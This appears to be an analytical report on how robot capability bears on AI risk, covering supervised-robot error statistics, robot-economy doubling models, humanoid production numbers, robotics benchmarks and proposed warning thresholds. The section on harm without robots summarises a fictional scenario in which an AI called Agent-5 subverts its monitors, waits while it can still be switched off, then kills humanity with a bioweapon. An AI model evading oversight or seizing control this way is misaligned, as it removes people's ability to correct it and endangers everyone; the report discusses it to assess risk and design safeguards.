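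1X's NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, according to Market Business News, so the remote experts owners can book will also provide some oversight.

A remote expert could have stopped GPT-6 Astra's slow movements in RoboHarm but can't prevent fast mistakes. If a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second, and the supervisor's reaction time and the connection delay add up to 1.5 seconds, the hand travels 75 cm before it stops. The robot therefore needs its own limits for sudden contact and loss of balance.

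Scheduling also misses some hazards, because the owner has to know in advance which tasks are dangerous, and most of the hazards in RoboHarm involved ordinary requests.

Supervised work can provide the evidence for reducing supervision. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers study each moment when a safety driver took over and work out whether the car would have crashed. 1X could do the same each time an expert steps in. If experts notice a share *d* of dangerous errors and find none in *n* tasks, the rule of three becomes

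p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

Suppose 1X wants to stop supervising towel folding once it can show fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 tasks. If experts notice every error, 1X needs 300,000 tasks with no dangerous error noticed, which takes 30 days in 1,000 homes at ten tasks per home per day. If they notice only half, it takes 60 days. 1X could estimate *d*, the share of errors the experts notice, by mixing recordings of known errors into the video they review and counting how many they catch.

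The company could then reduce supervision of that task in steps, for example by having one expert watch five robots. It would have to measure *d* again after each step, because an expert will probably miss more when watching five robots than when watching one. After a software update that changes how the robot handles towels, the company should return to full supervision until it has new results.

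## Robot capability in planning for advanced AI

A data centre needs people to replace failed parts, repair the cooling and keep the power on. An AI system running there might plan and write software better than any human, but it would eventually stop working without those workers.

Some researchers who study the largest risks from AI, such as people losing control of it, pay attention to robots because they expect that even a very advanced AI would depend on people for physical work. Robots that could build, repair and supply things would end that dependence. They could also help make more robots, so their numbers might grow quickly. People who do necessary work have leverage because they can refuse to do it, and they would keep that leverage until robots could replace them.

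Workers already use this kind of leverage against companies. Hindustan Times reported that in July 2026 Hyundai's union held its first full strike at the Ulsan plant in a decade, over the threat of robots to jobs. A strike like that works only while the factory can't run without the strikers.

| Premise | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs people for physical work | How much of that work robots can already do |
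| Capable robots would remove the need | Success at repair and assembly, hours without help |
| Robot numbers could grow quickly | Robots built per year, unit cost, AI's skill at designing robots |
| People have leverage until then | Number of people a robot fleet still needs |

### Two accounts of a robot economy

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this kind of growth an *industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025, *The industrial explosion*). In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three successive phases: AI directing human workers, "autonomous replicators" (machines that can make more of themselves without people), and manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, the limits natural resources would set, and whether one country could outgrow the rest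 of the world.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, gives dates for a similar sequence of events. In 2028 a superintelligent system called Agent-5 runs special economic zones in which the government waives most regulations. People build the first factories, following Agent-5's detailed instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this economy would double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's economy. Trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

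One of the scenario's reference points is a modern car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A simple model shows what else matters. Let *g* be the share of its own stock that a robot economy can produce in a year, *s* the share of output it puts into expansion, and *d* the share of the stock that wears out each year. Then

doubling time = ln 2 / (s × g − d)

If *g* is 1, *s* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the economy doubles in almost exactly one year. If the robots and machines last two years instead of ten, *d* rises to 0.5 and doubling takes 2.3 years, so durability matters as much as production speed. A car factory buys its steel, tyres and chips from other companies, so its output is weak evidence that a whole supply chain could copy itself in a year.

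The scenario also mentions plants and insects, some of which double in weeks. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected to treating biology as an upper limit on speed, because evolution did not select for the fastest possible design. But growth that fast would soon meet other limits. If robots doubled every week, a million would become a billion in ten weeks, and mines and power stations would have to expand to match.

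### Human workers directed by AI

Both accounts begin with human labour, so one objection is that an AI could expand industry a great deal before robots are any good. David Manheim argued in reply to Hadshar and Davidson that they may have underestimated this phase by assuming that most workers are about equally productive. If AI instructions bring every worker up to the level of the best, output rises by half if the best produce 1.5 times the average, and tenfold if they produce ten times the average. The larger figure seems more plausible for diagnosing a fault in a machine than for carrying boxes, where strength and walking speed limit output.

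These workers could in principle stop, but that may be difficult in practice. The workers in AI 2027 come for very high salaries, and someone who follows instructions one step at a time may not know what the factory is for. An AI would also need only some people to cooperate. Human labour therefore gives people leverage only if enough of them recognise a problem and act together.

How long people remain necessary depends mostly on the jobs that robots learn last. If robots take over 90% of the work of making each robot, the same human workforce can support at most ten times the output. At 99%, it can support up to a hundred times the output. In an economy that doubles every year, people would become the bottleneck after 3.3 years in the first case and 6.6 years in the second. An average success rate over many tasks is a poor guide to how long people will be needed, because a robot could be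 excellent at most of the tasks and still be unable to do the one that limits total output.

### Harm that needs no robots

An AI might also do enormous damage without any robots, for example through cyberattacks or by manipulating governments. AI 2027 supports this objection. In its scenario, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the robot economy exists. By then Agent-5 has subverted the systems that monitor it and become a trusted adviser to officials, which robot benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

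But the same scenario shows why robots could matter. Agent-5 avoids an open coup in 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. The AI turns on humanity with a biological weapon only after it has enough robots to do without people. Robot capability therefore matters mainly to the danger that an AI would deliberately get rid of people it would otherwise depend on.

Even there, dependence on people deters only an AI that plans ahead and would lose something if they were gone. It does not protect against a person who uses AI to make a weapon, or against an AI that causes a disaster by mistake.

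### Sixty thousand humanoids a year

A software update can improve robots' skill, but the number of robots depends on factories, parts and energy. According to market research quoted by Hindustan Times, companies shipped 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The researchers expected shipments of about 60,000 for the whole year, nearly triple the 2025 total, and revenue of about $1.6 billion. That is roughly $27,000 per robot, averaged across small, cheap models and full-sized ones.

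Sixty thousand robots a year is 5,000 a month, and the scenario's million a month is 200 times that. If production kept tripling every year, it would reach a million a month in 2031. To reach it by the end of 2028, production would have to grow more than eightfold each year. The comparison is rough because the scenario's factories make many kinds of robot. Including industrial robots narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Deloitte predicted that the number of industrial robots installed worldwide would pass 5 million in 2025 and could reach 5.5 million in 2026. That is growth of about 500,000 a year, so the scenario's factories would make as many robots in a month as that total gains in two years.

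Parts are probably a bigger obstacle than money to building a million robots a month. At $27,000 each, the robots would cost about $320 billion a year, and investors in the scenario put in trillions. But Tesla's Optimus Gen 3 has 50 actuators for its hands, so building a million a month would require 50 million hand actuators a month. Elon Musk blamed an earlier slowdown in Optimus production on China's restrictions on exports of rare-earth magnets. Energy to run the robots would matter less at first. If each used 500 watts on average, a million would need 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

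Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, describes the view of sceptics who expect the changes brought by AI to take decades. They think factory construction times and regulation will slow automation, while limits on computing power will slow AI research. In the scenario, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

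The scenario's solution to the factory problem is to convert existing plants, as governments did in the Second World War when they had car factories make planes and tanks. It assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion faster. Conversion is realistic, since Tesla has already given part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to Optimus production. But a converted plant still needs magnets, and opening a new mine takes time even with better management. A million robots a month by 2028 therefore looks unlikely, though very fast growth later remains possible.

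### Repair, assembly and hours without help

A robot economy would need machines that can fix other machines, often where nobody has arranged the parts beforehand. Current robots are far from this. The most similar job in Epoch AI's survey was furniture assembly, which was still at the earliest stage in February 2026.

Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take "many years — maybe even decades" to solve. One of them is transfer, or applying learned skills to new objects. In May 2026 its reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse, at about 40 seconds per item. Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product, whereas a repair robot would constantly encounter unfamiliar parts.

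The other problem is that robots struggle with long tasks. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember what it has done for up to 15 minutes, which is too short for many repairs. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried about this and thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general AI models. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated from short tasks this way, because people often change their plan after discovering something during a small step. For example, a mechanic who finds a cracked housing while changing a bearing has to rethink the whole repair.

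Supplying a factory also requires finding one's way around it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on controlling a real four-legged robot at Anthropic, and none completed a loop of the office corridors. One model walked the robot into a small bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another steered towards a glass door because its target was reflected in the glass. The paper came out in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

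We can use the hours a robot works without help to estimate how many people a fleet needs. PhAIL's first results implied one worker for every four robots, so a million robots would need about 250,000 people to look after them. If each robot instead stopped once per eight-hour shift, for ten minutes, about 21,000 people would be enough. Those people would still have leverage, but an AI could replace or persuade them more easily than it could 250,000.

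### Can AI design the robots?

AI could speed up progress in robotics by doing the engineering. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models as robot engineers on 51 simulated tasks. The models operated robots, trained policies, wrote software to interpret sensor data and designed mechanical parts. The overall index weights these four kinds of work equally. The table shows four of the models, with averages for each kind of work calculated from the published scores.

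| Model | Operating robots | Training policies | Perception | Mechanical design | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3 | 71.4 | 82.0 | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 69.9 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.9 | 45.4 | 8.5 | 33.5 | 24.3 |

Anthropic's Opus models more than doubled their index score in about two months, between the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July. Part of the rise in mechanical design is misleading, because Opus 4.8 scored exactly 15 on one of the two design tasks, the maximum for a design that fails a basic check. On the other task, the score rose only from 52 to 56.

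In the task with the 15-point cap, the model designs a wheeled base that must work with three different robot arms and hold a load at 12 points on a shelf without tipping over. Most designs passed the structural checks, but every model scored zero for its safety margin against tipping. The worst of the three arms determines that score, so a base could score zero and still be stable with another arm. Still, an inadequate margin is a basic mistake for a machine that has to lift things, and the instructions said that stability mattered.

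The models also had trouble preparing policies for conditions they hadn't seen. When Ma and colleagues added disturbances that were absent during development, success rates were 19 points lower than during development in one simulator and 41 points lower in another.

These results are evidence that AI can do much of the software work in robotics, at least in simulation, but much weaker evidence that it can design better hardware. The index combines different scoring rules and includes no human engineers for comparison, so Astra's score of 73.4 does not mean that it can do 73% of an engineer's job. Running Astra on all 51 tasks cost about $3,900, so a company could afford to let it try many designs.

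Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much AI helps people program a real robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them roboticists, split into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long. The best Claude model at the time could not do the tasks alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

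Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked by itself while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, compare the times for four tasks that both teams had finished, which included connecting to the robot's sensors:

| Who did the work | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
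| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three runs | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Each human condition had only one team, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The speed-up concerns software, however. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to bring the ball back. An experienced researcher programmed the robot to do this, so its hardware was not the obstacle.

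### A better robot without new hardware

The jump from 5% to 95% on Robocurve's block-and-bowl task came from a new model, GPT-6 Astra, not a new robot. According to Understanding Robots, people soon used Astra to slice cucumbers, and an OpenAI employee used it with a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

This makes robot capability hard to oversee. The United States has banned imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, but the ban doesn't affect what a new model can do with the robots already in the country. AI companies may also improve robot capability without aiming to. Ilie and colleagues say Claude's progress came from general scaling rather than a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills.

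A new model doesn't improve every robot. Many of the world's industrial arms run fixed programs inside fenced cells, and a language model can't control them until someone connects it. It would therefore be useful to track the number of robots that accept commands from outside models. That number could rise quickly even in a year when factories built few new robots.

Testing a model before release would help, but the results also depend on its harness, the tools and controls it is given. When Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the camera image to identify objects and measure their distance, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. They conclude that evaluators should treat a model's access to tools and controls as a core part of what they test. They also want better ways to limit physical access, so that a system can move some objects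 but not others.

Withholding ready-made tools may become a weaker safeguard as models improve. In *RLE-Bench*, ready-made software for perception and grasping helped most models but made little difference to Astra, which did well with basic controls. Astra also scored 86.2 on a test in which it had to write tools and a manual for other AI agents to use on a new kitchen task.

### Choosing a warning threshold

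AI companies' safety frameworks often use thresholds, levels of ability at which a company adds safeguards. A robot threshold could be based on the combined score that Berman and colleagues calculate across several robot bodies, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Neither their study nor *RLE-Bench* specifies a score that should trigger safeguards. An average over balancing, walking and grasping would also be a poor guide to whether a model could keep a factory running.

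A threshold based on the leverage argument would have to involve work that an AI now needs people to do. For example, evaluators could ask a robot to replace a worn motor in another robot without human help, using parts it has never handled. They could set a first warning at a 10% success rate and a second at 90%. If the odds of success doubled every five months, close to the pace over two years for simpler tasks, the second warning would come about 32 months after the first. At the pace of autumn 2026, when the leading policy's odds of outscoring a fixed rival doubled every five weeks, the gap would be about seven months.

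A single release could also skip the interval, as Astra did on the block task. A company that tested only after release would then get both warnings at once, when people were already connecting the model to robots.
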